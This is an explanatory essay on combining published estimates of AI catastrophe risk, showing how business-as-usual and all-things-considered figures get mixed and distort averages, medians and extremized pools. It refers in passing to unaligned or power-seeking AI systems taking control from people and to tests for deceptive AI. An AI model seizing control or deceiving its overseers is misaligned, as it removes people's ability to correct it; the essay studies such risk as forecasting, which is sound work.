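# Pooling AI catastrophe estimates that assume different responses from society

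## What an AI risk estimate assumes about society's response

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. He put the risk from unaligned artificial intelligence, the largest part of the total, at about 1 in 10. Unaligned AI roughly means AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human values and take control of the future away from people.

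Other researchers have also published figures, and someone who wants a single number could pool them, which means combining several people's probabilities into one, usually with some kind of average. But the figures may be estimates of different things. Some people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe assume that governments, companies and the public carry on much as they do today, while others allow for what people will do as the danger becomes clearer. Two experts could agree about everything, including how society is likely to respond, and still publish different numbers because their estimates are based on different assumptions about that response.

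Ord is in the second group. He states in the book that his 1 in 6 already allows for substantial efforts to reduce the risks. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber gun. Humanity will probably remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, and with real effort might remove the other. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said of the 1 in 6, "That's not a business as usual estimate", and guessed about 1 in 3 for a century in which people mostly go on ignoring the risks.

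Ord's business-as-usual estimate of 1 in 3 covers every risk in the book together, and he doesn't say how much of the extra danger comes from AI. His AI figure under business as usual could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 10, if none of the extra danger came from AI, to a little over a quarter, if all of it did. Ord also splits his 10% for AI into a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. That 20% is not a business-as-usual estimate, because it still allows for whatever people do to make the technology safe.

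Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the trouble with publishing a business-as-usual estimate, and letting readers adjust it themselves, is that business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that effort to reduce the risk stays at today's level, or that it keeps growing along its present path. A plain probability is at least clear, because it is your best guess of the chance that the catastrophe happens. He granted that this is awkward too, since the author of a book full of advice has to guess whether anyone will follow it. He suggested that the business-as-usual figure, 1 in 3, might in some sense be the better headline, because it is closer to the amount of risk that people could remove if they really tried.

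Ord expects society to respond because he thinks that as AI and biotechnology mature, there will be unmistakable signs of their power, and probably some near misses, which will alert people if the arguments haven't already. The record since then is mixed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he observed that Covid had united people against a common threat for only a few months before politics took over, and that Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. On AI, by contrast, he saw a remarkable shift in government attention within 16 months, though the commercial race was also worsening. He left his 1 in 10 estimate roughly unchanged. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume, because gradual progress would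 make the threat visible to both sides.

None of these figures is precise. Ord's caption warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book's table, found that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that Ord never quite says what "unaligned AI" covers, such as whether it includes a dictator's deliberate misuse of an obedient system. The factor of two from the response assumption can look minor by comparison, but while reducing uncertainty about the size of the risk takes research, estimators can remove this factor by stating what response from society they assume.

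### Terms and a worked example

A *response*, from here on, means action by governments, companies or the public that reduces AI risk beyond what they are already doing. *Business as usual* is the assumption that present practices continue and no further response comes. Present practices include some safety work, so business as usual is not the same as doing nothing. Five quantities follow:

- *a*, the business-as-usual estimate: the probability of catastrophe if no further response comes.
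- *b*, the with-response estimate: the probability of catastrophe if a specified response comes.
- *q*, the response probability: the probability that the specified response comes.
- *u*, the all-things-considered estimate: the probability of catastrophe averaged over whether the response comes.
- *D*, the response discount: the share by which allowing for a possible response lowers the business-as-usual estimate.

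There are two routes to catastrophe, and they exclude each other. Either no response comes and catastrophe follows, which has probability (1 − *q*) × *a*, or the response comes and catastrophe follows anyway, which has probability *q* × *b*. Adding the two gives the formula on which the rest depends:

*u* = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

The all-things-considered estimate is an average of the other two estimates, weighted by the chances that society does not respond and that it does.

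An expert might put the risk at 30% if no response comes (*a*) and 10% if one does (*b*), and give the response a 60% chance of coming (*q*). Out of 100 possible futures, 40 would then have no response, and 30% of those, or 12, would end in catastrophe. The other 60 would have a response, and 10% of those, or 6, would end in catastrophe. That makes 18 catastrophes in 100 futures, so *u* = 18%.

The response discount is *D* = 1 − *u*/*a*, which here is 1 − 18/30, or 40%. Substituting the formula for *u* and rearranging gives a version that shows where the discount comes from:

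*D* = *q*(1 − *b*/*a*)

The term in brackets is the share of the risk that the response removes if it comes, in this case two thirds. Multiplying it by the 60% chance that the response comes gives 40% again. The discount therefore combines a judgment about politics with a judgment about how well the measures would work, and nobody can recover either one from *D* alone. Ord's total-risk figures imply a discount of 50%, which would fit a response that is certain to come and halves the risk equally as well as one that has a 50% chance of coming and eliminates it.

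The expert in the example could truthfully make any of these three statements:

| Statement | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "If no response comes, the risk is 30%." | *a* | 30% |
| "If the response comes, the risk is 10%." | *b* | 10% |
| "Taking everything into account, the risk is 18%." | *u* | 18% |

Headlines and spreadsheets tend to drop the opening clauses, which makes one person's consistent opinion look like a threefold disagreement. The 18% also differs from the other two figures because it reflects the expert's current uncertainty about the response. Once it becomes clear whether the response has come, the estimate should move to 30% or 10%, even if the expert has learned nothing new about AI itself. Until then, it also moves with the political outlook. If the expert came to think the response had only a 20% chance, *u* would rise to 26%, while *a* and *b* would not change.

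Treating society's response as yes or no is a simplification. Ord's revolver has three outcomes, with two bullets left, one, or none. Governments can act early or late, and they can do a lot or very little. The formula can cover any number of responses, including business as usual, by multiplying the probability of each by the risk that would remain and adding the results. Suppose the 60% in the example combines a 40% chance of a weak response that leaves a 13% risk and a 20% chance of a strong one that leaves 4%. The weighted average of those two risks is still 10%, and *u* is still 18%. The two-way version therefore gives the same result, provided that *b* is a weighted average over the responses that might actually come. It gives the wrong result when someone pairs the probability of *any* response with the risk that would remain after the *best* one.

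Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, shows why that pairing matters. Barnett thought governments would very probably regulate AI, and gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. That is a *q* for an unusually well specified response. But Barnett also allowed that aggressive action might barely change the chance of extinction, because the rules are badly designed or the technical problem is too hard for any normal amount of regulation. For example, *q* could be 90% while *a* is 30% and *b* is 28%, and the discount would then be only 6%.

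An estimate can also fall because people learn more about the risk, without any response from society. Ord uses climate change as an example. Efforts to cut emissions have reduced the risk by putting the world on a lower emissions path than business as usual would have. Separately, scientists have narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This makes extreme warming look less likely than it did, but only because people learned that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, if researchers discover that advanced AI systems are easier to control than they feared, *a* and *b* both fall, but that fall is not part of *D*.

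### Predictions, warnings and sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, drew much the same distinction in everyday language four years before Ord's book. A pure prediction, which corresponds to *u*, is "what I would bet will happen", and a warning, which corresponds to *a*, is a statement of what will happen unless people take appropriate action. Schubert complains that people shift between the two, so their statements are too gloomy when read as predictions.

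Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He calls this *sleepwalk bias*, because the forecaster too readily assumes that everyone will sleepwalk into the catastrophe. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the Y2K computer bug. He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. The second is that people blur warnings and predictions, perhaps sometimes deliberately. Everyone knows that some action will be taken, so warning that "disaster will follow if we do nothing" does less to change behaviour than flatly predicting disaster.

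These are different mistakes, as the running example shows. Suppose 18% is the right all-things-considered figure. An expert who believes this but offers the 30% as a plain prediction has mislabelled a sound estimate, and asking what the expert assumed would clear it up. An expert who thinks the response has only a 20% chance of happening will report 26%. That figure is correctly labelled but rests on a mistaken view of how people behave, which more careful wording won't fix.

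The evidence for the bias is not very good so far. Readers of Schubert's post cited the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as cases in which people did walk into disaster. Schubert replied that the claim concerns the average error, and that a disaster counts against it only if forecasters had wrongly expected people to prevent it. That is fair, but a list of averted disasters doesn't establish an average error either. One commenter proposed checking how a representative sample of past predictions and warnings turned out, but conceded that this would be hard. Cases like Y2K pose a deeper problem because people did act, so nobody observed what would have happened if they hadn't.

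Sleepwalk bias seems common, so it would not be surprising to find it among people who study existential risk. But Schubert allowed that they may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it, because they have thought about these questions a great deal. An overcorrecting expert who put the response at 90% when 60% was right would report a risk of 12% instead of 18%, which would be too optimistic. The general tendency therefore doesn't show which way a particular expert's estimate is off, and a reader who lowers that estimate to account for sleepwalk bias may be repeating a correction the expert has already made. Schubert also didn't want anyone to relax, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves by discouraging action, just as pessimistic ones can by prompting it.

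After comments came in, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react. It may be hard to observe, or it may be unclear whether it is coming at all; Schubert put the financial crisis here and, tentatively, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas). It may be visible but not vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns, as with climate change. Conflict or free-riding may hinder the response. Or the problem may be technically harder than first thought. This last condition mostly raises *b*, while the others mainly lower *q*. Schubert guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between disasters that fit these conditions and disasters that don't. If so, a single correction applied to every risk would be wrong for most of them, and AI needs its own estimate of *q*.

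People who know the subject well disagree about what that estimate should be. Barnett describes a genre of AI risk stories that assume, usually implicitly, "an inattentive humanity". In one of them, by Marius Hobbhahn, AI systems cause a string of alarming incidents and the public forgets each as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert objected that people understand oil spills, and that harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them far more. Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert's view, since leading scientists warned publicly of extinction and governments started to act while AI was still doing little damage. Those events are decent evidence that people will pay attention, but much weaker evidence about *b*, because people had not yet had to make a dangerous system safe.

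The simplest remedy is to publish separate forecasts of the risk with and without a response from society. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later post that builds on Schubert's, recommends this so that the no-response forecast can serve as a warning without being presented as a prediction. Its author also suspects that AI risk estimates vary enormously, even among people who have thought about the subject for years, at least partly because they assume different responses without saying so. The post has no data on how much of the variation this would explain, and finding out depends partly on how each survey or author worded the question.

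## Which assumptions published estimates make

Whether a published figure is *a*, *b* or *u* depends on the exact wording of the question. Most of the well-known questions don't mention society's response. A few estimators assume no further response, and a few allow for the response they expect. The largest survey gave no instruction either way, so readers have to guess what respondents assumed.

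One way to tell which assumption an estimate makes is to ask whether it would change if governments signed a strong AI treaty tomorrow. An all-things-considered estimate should fall, while a business-as-usual estimate should not change, because it already assumes there is no such treaty. Nobody has asked this question of the people behind most published figures, so readers have to infer the assumption from their wording and written reasons.

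### Surveys that leave the response unstated

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,321 of them what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The question set no deadline and did not specify what governments or companies would do.

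Taken literally, this question calls for *u*, since a plain probability has to cover everything that might happen along the way. But a machine learning researcher could easily answer it by imagining that the technology advances while the rest of the world stays the same. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's course, which include much of society's response. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority, but this doesn't show whether they expected that to happen or included it in their answers. The 5% therefore belongs with the estimates that don't state their assumptions about society's response.

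Grace and colleagues gave two other randomly chosen groups slightly different questions. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and gave a mean of 14.4%. Asking about human inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. These higher figures are odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Changing a few words unrelated to society's response doubled the median, which is as big a difference as the gap between Ord's two figures for total risk. The medians probably exaggerate the effect, since people tend to give round numbers such as 5 and 10, and the means for the original and loss-of-control questions differ by only about a fifth.

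In a different question, the survey asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and told them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group, which was asked about occupations instead of tasks and wasn't given this instruction, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues mention the instruction as a possible cause of the gap, but the two sets of questions differed in other ways, so its effect is unknown. Reading the same assumption into the 5% adds a condition that the extinction question didn't have.

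Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics objected that the choice of conferences was still too narrow. Another survey, described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that existential risk was not among researchers' ten most common worries. That is compatible with a median of 5%, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something more likely.

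People who work on these risks give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were attending the same summit answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34.1%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The group is self-selected, since most had presumably decided that the risk was serious before they entered the field. The question also doesn't mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause.

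It doesn't mention a response, though some comments hint at what respondents assumed. One respondent expected competition between companies and countries to produce a superintelligence that nobody could control, which amounts to a forecast that any response will fail. Another wanted to prepare now so that society reacts well if a smaller crisis comes first. Both had evidently thought about the response, which is some reason to read their figures as *u*, but two comments are weak evidence of what all 59 respondents assumed.

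### Forecasts that allow for a response

Ord's 10% for AI is the clearest all-things-considered estimate, because he explained what he had allowed for. Readers have to infer what other estimates allow for. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction" or reduce the world's population below 5,000. The median for 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts, according to the summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers.

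That sentence doesn't specify how society will respond, but in the explanations they had to write, the forecasters treated the response as something to predict rather than assuming there would be none. Some expected regulation to reduce the risk and others expected it to fail. Some thought AI safety research would keep growing, while others feared that collective action problems would leave it underfunded. The tournament's figures are therefore probably all-things-considered estimates, though not every participant necessarily reasoned this way.

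The tournament's forecasters were asked about a narrow event. If AI systems took permanent control and left 10,000 people alive, that would count under Grace and colleagues' question but not under the tournament's. When the forecasters instead considered the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. The experts' figure quadrupled because the event was different, while their assumptions about society stayed the same.

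The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070, which Hadshar lists for comparison, also looks like *u*. He multiplied a chain of probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that it becomes feasible to build the relevant kind of AI. The first four steps give about a 14% chance that power-seeking AI systems do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. His final 5% implies a little over a one-in-three chance that permanent catastrophe follows such damage, and that probability has to account for whatever people do in response.

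Even among people who answer the same question, most of the disagreement seems to come from something other than response assumptions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. The organisers later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. For response assumptions alone to explain that gap, the response discount would have to be 99.4%.

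*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that the disagreement is more likely to come from how experts see AI. The 111 AI experts it surveyed tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. About 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", a view that safety researchers rejected much more firmly than other academics did. This is partly a belief about *b*, since anyone who holds it thinks an effective response would be easy. The survey didn't collect probabilities of catastrophe, so we can't tell from it how much this belief affects them, but stating the response assumption would not remove the disagreement.

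### A question that rules out intervention

Few estimates explicitly exclude a response from society. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, collected some by reusing the 2023 question and adding, "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." They put this question to the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

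About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after survey answers for 89 of them. Respondents chose from seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". Beforehand, the median answer was 40–60% and the mean, with each range counted at its midpoint, was 50.5%. Afterwards, the median was 60–80% and the mean was 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 chose a higher range and 6 a lower one. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them.

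Only the answers from before the talk are useful for comparison with the 2023 survey. Their median is 50%, about ten times the survey's 5%. If the added clause explained the whole gap, the response discount would be 90%, meaning AI researchers expect society to remove nine tenths of the risk. Using the means instead of the medians would give a discount of 68%. Neither figure is a sound estimate, because so much else differed.

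Kestin and Soares's respondents had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and about half worked outside academia, whereas Grace and colleagues surveyed published AI researchers. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time. The researchers in 2023 typed a number, while the Harvard audience picked from seven ranges, five of which lie entirely above 20%. A respondent without a firm view who picked the middle range would have chosen 40–60%, which is where the median fell. Kestin and Soares list these differences and suggest only that the clause "may have pushed estimates upward".

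The February summit is a slightly closer comparison because its attendees answered only a month before the Harvard audience and had also chosen to attend an event about the risk. Their question had no clause about society's response, and their median was 25%, half that of the Harvard audience. The clause may explain some of this gap, but so may the answer ranges, the 2100 deadline, or differences between professionals and a public audience. A researcher could isolate the clause's effect by showing it to a random half of one group. Grace and colleagues randomised their question wordings, but none of the versions varied society's response. The MIT Delphi study instead asked the same experts for estimates with and without a response.

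The clause also differs slightly from business as usual. It excludes intervention from outside the companies but not additional safety work by the companies themselves, which counts as a response too. It may also exclude too much, if respondents took "largely unimpeded" to mean that existing rules would lapse. The Harvard figures are therefore close to *a* but not equal to it.

| Estimate | Event | Horizon | Who answered | Result | Response assumption |
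|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next hundred years | One author | 10% | All things considered, stated |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | One author | 5% | All things considered, inferred |
| 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 88 superforecasters; 29 AI experts | Medians 0.38% and 3% | All things considered, inferred |
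| Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Unstated |
| February 2026 summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 AI safety and existential risk leaders | Median 25%, mean 34.1% | Unstated |
| Kestin and Soares | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 89 attendees, before the talk | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% | Close to business as usual, stated |

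No two rows differ only in the last column, so subtracting one result from another can't measure the effect of the response assumption.

### How readers misclassify estimates

The easiest mistake when copying an estimate is to leave out its condition. Kestin and Soares's abstract mentions unimpeded development once, and the next sentence gives the median after the talk as 70% for "the probability of existential risk from advanced AI". Anyone who copies only that sentence reports a figure close to *a* without its assumption.

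McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made a subtler mistake with Ord's 10%, which averages over worlds where humanity invests significant effort and worlds where it doesn't. McAleese correctly observed that Ord had allowed for the effort humanity is likely to make, but concluded that "the probability is 10% conditional on this fact". This would be right if "conditional on" meant "taking into account". Later, however, McAleese describes the 10% as the risk "given that humanity has invested significant effort", which would be *b*, the risk in a world where the effort happens.

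Suppose, for illustration, that an expert puts the risk at 20% without a response and 7.5% with one, and thinks a response is 80% likely. The expert's overall estimate, *u*, is then 10%. A reader who mistakes this for *b*, the risk that remains after a response, overstates *b* by a third. If the reader then accounts for the 20% chance of no response, the result is 12% instead of 10%.

McAleese also equated business as usual with a scenario "without any effort to align AI", although present practices include some effort. McAleese thought the risk could be 90% or higher for a superintelligence built with no alignment work, and chose 50% for one built in 2022, using 10% and 90% as bounds. Equating the two scenarios probably did little harm to McAleese's argument, which required only a rough order of magnitude, but it would matter to someone pooling estimates that differ by a factor of two.

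Estimates that assume a technology will be built can also be confused with estimates that don't. McAleese lists Ord's 10% beside an 18% average from a 2014 survey, in which experts judged what human-level machines would do once they existed. Ord's comparable figure is 20%, his estimate of the risk of losing control *if* people build something more intelligent than humanity. Hadshar reports that superforecasters who gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100 raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. These conditions concern the technology, and the estimates can still average over what society does about it.

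A question can also mention an inadequate response from society without asking people to assume it. In May 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated how likely it was that too little technical research on AI safety would leave the future far worse than it might have been. The median was 20%. The shortage of research is part of the event whose probability they gave, so this is not a business-as-usual estimate, though it can look like one. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of too little research, and a 40% chance that the shortage would then make the future far worse, should have answered 20%. If asked to assume the shortage, the same person should have answered 40%.

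### Do AI risk stories assume that society does little?

Matthew Barnett's complaint about "an inattentive humanity" concerned stories about AI risk more than published percentages. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett found this assumption most apparent in stories where a small team builds an AI in obscurity and it overpowers the world within weeks or hours. Barnett accepted that inaction makes sense in such a story, since governments would have little to regulate until it was too late, but thought the story had become very unlikely because capabilities would grow visibly over years.

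A story in which nobody acts can be a warning about *a* or a prediction that *q* is low, and you can't tell which from the plot alone. The distinction hardly matters in the sudden version, because if events move too fast for any response to help, *b* is nearly as high as *a*, and *u* has to lie between them. It matters much more for people who expect gradual progress, because in their forecasts society has time to do something useful.

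Several readers agreed with Barnett. One, who posted as JWS, blamed a libertarian distrust of government among Bay Area researchers, a habit of avoiding politics, and a tendency to treat AI risk as a purely technical problem. JWS wanted risk estimates to include political attention and the effectiveness of governance as explicit inputs, and complained that two well-known models of AI progress had no political inputs. Sammy Martin offered a kinder explanation. Martin thought that people who saw in 2021 how important AI would become had mistaken governments' inaction for incapacity, when officials had not yet understood the evidence.

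Martin also thought events had already disproved the idea that policymakers would ignore deceptive AI, since Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test for it. But a plan to build tests doesn't show that the tests will work. Greg Colbourn was more pessimistic about *b*, arguing that ordinary regulation might not be enough and worrying that a moratorium was not under consideration at Britain's AI summit in November 2023.

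Ulrik Horn questioned whether society's response was happening by default. Politicians may have been paying attention partly because organisations concerned about existential risk had spent years advising them, in which case attention could fade if those organisations lost their funding. Horn's evidence was a ranking of think tanks, whose method Horn had not examined closely. Even so, anyone making a business-as-usual estimate has to decide whether present practices include the advocacy already under way, and whether new laws won by that advocacy count as a further response.

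Harrison Durland asked for case studies, or a base rate, showing how often a burst of political talk leads to real action. Durland accepted that the events of 2023 should shift the views of people, such as Soares, who expected governments to do nothing useful, but still feared that governments would delay action, weaken it or divert it to less serious risks. Such a base rate would give estimators a firmer basis for *q* than recent headlines.

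## What the average of mixed estimates measures

Surveys that don't specify what societal response to assume probably collect business-as-usual estimates from some experts and all-things-considered estimates from others. It is easier to see what the average of these estimates measures if we assume the experts differ in no other way.

Suppose that everyone in a survey holds the beliefs from the earlier example: a 30% risk if no response comes (*a*), a 10% risk if one does (*b*), and a 60% chance that it comes (*q*). Each expert's all-things-considered estimate (*u*) is then 18%, and the response discount (*D*) is 40%. The survey asks for "the probability of an AI catastrophe" and nothing more. A share *s* of the experts assume business as usual and write 30%. The rest write 18%. The mean is

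mean = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*

Because *u* = *a*(1 − *D*), this becomes

mean = *a*(1 − (1 − *s*)*D*)

The mean is therefore the business-as-usual estimate reduced by a fraction of the response discount, and that fraction is the share of experts who gave all-things-considered estimates. If half of them did, the reduction is half of 40%, or 20%, and the mean is 30% × 0.8 = 24%.

No expert in the survey would give 24% as the answer to either question. To find out who would, replace *D* with *q*(1 − *b*/*a*):

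mean = *a* − (1 − *s*)*q*(*a* − *b*)

The all-things-considered estimate is *a* − *q*(*a* − *b*), and the mean has the same form with (1 − *s*)*q* in place of *q*. So the mean is the all-things-considered estimate of an imaginary expert who agrees with the others about *a* and *b* but gives the response a probability of only (1 − *s*)*q*. If *s* is one half, that probability is 30%, while every real expert puts it at 60%. It is lower because some experts left the response out of their answers, and averaging those answers with the rest counts these experts as sure the response won't come.

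| Share assuming business as usual (*s*) | Mean | Response probability the mean implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 60% |
| 25% | 21% | 45% |
| 50% | 24% | 30% |
| 75% | 27% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% |

Anyone who treats the 24% as an all-things-considered estimate will also draw wrong conclusions from it. Suppose a reader learns separately that these experts think the response is 60% likely and put the risk at 10% if it happens. The reader would then calculate a 45% risk without a response, since 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 10% = 24%, but every expert in the survey puts that risk at 30%.

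### Spurious disagreement and spurious trends

The survey's answers fall into two clusters 12 points apart, though the experts agree about everything. If machine learning researchers tend to assume business as usual and professional forecasters tend to predict society's response, the two professions will give different answers. An analyst looking for the cause of the gap could then report that researchers are more worried about AI than forecasters are, when the two groups only read the question differently. A debate between them wouldn't close the gap unless someone asked what the others had assumed.

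Expert surveys in other fields have had this problem. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes a study in which experts judged two flame retardants. The experts later argued that individual readings of the questions might have influenced the results. They also defined "policy action" differently, which could have affected one of the two questionnaires. Policy action is close to what *response* means here, so a survey on AI could easily go wrong in the same way. The study doesn't measure how much the different definitions mattered.

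*The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* gives some idea of how much discussion can narrow the spread of answers. Experts estimated how well African species survive under different land uses, discussed their answers as a group, and then estimated again. The discussion was partly meant to make their readings of the questions more consistent. The standard error fell for 85% of the scores for land vertebrates and 88% of those for plants. But the experts also shared evidence and may have influenced one another, so the drop can't be attributed to clearer questions alone.

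Mixing the two kinds of estimate can also hide disagreement. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 30% if society doesn't respond and 18% all things considered, and reports the 18%. Another puts it at 18% if society doesn't respond and 11% all things considered, and also reports the 18%. They seem to agree, but the first expert thinks AI is much more dangerous than the second does.

Recruiting more experts doesn't separate the two readings of the question. Suppose each expert is equally likely to read it either way, and each answer also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 experts, the 95% confidence interval around the mean runs from about 22% to 26%. With 2,500, it runs from about 23.5% to 24.5%. The random errors cancel as the sample grows, but the average settles on 24%. Even the smaller survey appears to rule out both 18% and 30%, the answers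 under the two readings.

The mean can also shift between surveys because *s* changes. If 30% of the experts assume business as usual in one survey and 70% do in the next, the mean rises from 21.6% to 26.4% without anyone changing their mind, and readers could mistake the rise for growing alarm. A change in *s* can also hide a real change of opinion. Suppose good political news raises everyone's *q* from 60% to 80%, which lowers *u* from 18% to 14%, while *s* rises from 25% to 50%. The mean then rises from 21% to 22%, although every expert has become more optimistic.

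When experts really disagree, the mean also depends on which of them assume business as usual. Suppose half of a group is worried, with estimates of 50% under business as usual and 30% all things considered, and the other half is calm, with estimates of 10% and 6%. The group's true averages are again 30% and 18%. If the worried half assumes business as usual and the calm half doesn't, the mean is 28%. If only the calm half does, the mean is 20%. In both cases *s* is one half, so knowing *s* isn't enough to work out what the group believes.

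### Medians, odds and extremizing

The mean is only one way to pool probabilities. Forecasters often prefer one of three others:

- The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if their number is even.
- The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* experts together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability. It gives more weight than the mean does to a very small or very large probability.
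- *Extremizing* raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the result away from 50%. The usual reason for doing this is that each expert holds only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious.

If equal numbers of experts answer 30% and 18%, the odds are 0.429 and 0.220. The square root of their product is 0.307, which is a probability of about 23.5%. Extremizing by raising these pooled odds to the power of 1.5 gives a probability of 14.5%. A power of 2.5 gives about 5%, which is lower than the 10% risk that every expert expects even if the response comes.

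A group of five experts shows what happens when one person changes interpretation:

| Pooling rule | Two of five assume business as usual | Three of five assume business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.8% | 25.2% |
| Median | 18% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 22.3% | 24.7% |
| The same, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 13.3% | 15.8% |

Unlike the others, the median always gives the correct answer to one of the two questions. Which one depends on the majority's interpretation, and one person changing interpretation moves the median from 18% to 30%. If you had good reason to think that most respondents gave all-things-considered estimates, that would be an argument for the median, because a minority who didn't would not affect it.

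The median mostly loses that advantage when the answers are scattered, as they are in any real survey. With random errors of 10 points, and a fifth of the experts assuming business as usual, the median of a large survey is about 20.1% and the mean is 20.4%. The median also no longer jumps. It rises from 22.7% to 25.3% as *s* goes from 40% to 60%, almost exactly as the mean does.

The geometric mean of odds differs from the ordinary mean by only half a percentage point here, while each is 6 points from a correct answer. The choice between them matters more at low probabilities. If half the answers were 1% and half were 0.1%, the mean would be 0.55% and the geometric mean of odds about 0.32%, though neither would be a correct answer to either question.

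Extremizing with a power of about 1.28 would turn 23.5% into 18%, but nobody could find that power without already knowing the answer. The reason for extremizing also doesn't apply here, because no expert has evidence that the others lack. Even if all five experts had written 18%, a power of 1.5 would turn that into 9.3%.

### Why no pooling rule can fix the mismatch

Suppose a survey of a hundred experts returns fifty estimates of 30% and fifty of 18%. The experts might agree with each other, but half estimated the risk under business as usual and half estimated it all things considered. In that case, the group's all-things-considered estimate is 18%. Or they might all have answered all things considered and disagree, in which case 24% is a reasonable summary. A pooling rule that uses only the numbers gives the same result in both cases, so it can't be correct in both. Pooling the estimates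 correctly requires knowing which question each expert answered.

Philosophers and statisticians who study pooling usually assume this problem away at the start. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define a pooling function as a rule that takes each person's probabilities for a shared set of events, called the *agenda*, and returns one collective set of probabilities for the same events. Applied to the survey, the definition asks for each expert's complete opinion:

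| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response comes | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| No response comes | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Total | 18% | 82% | 100% |

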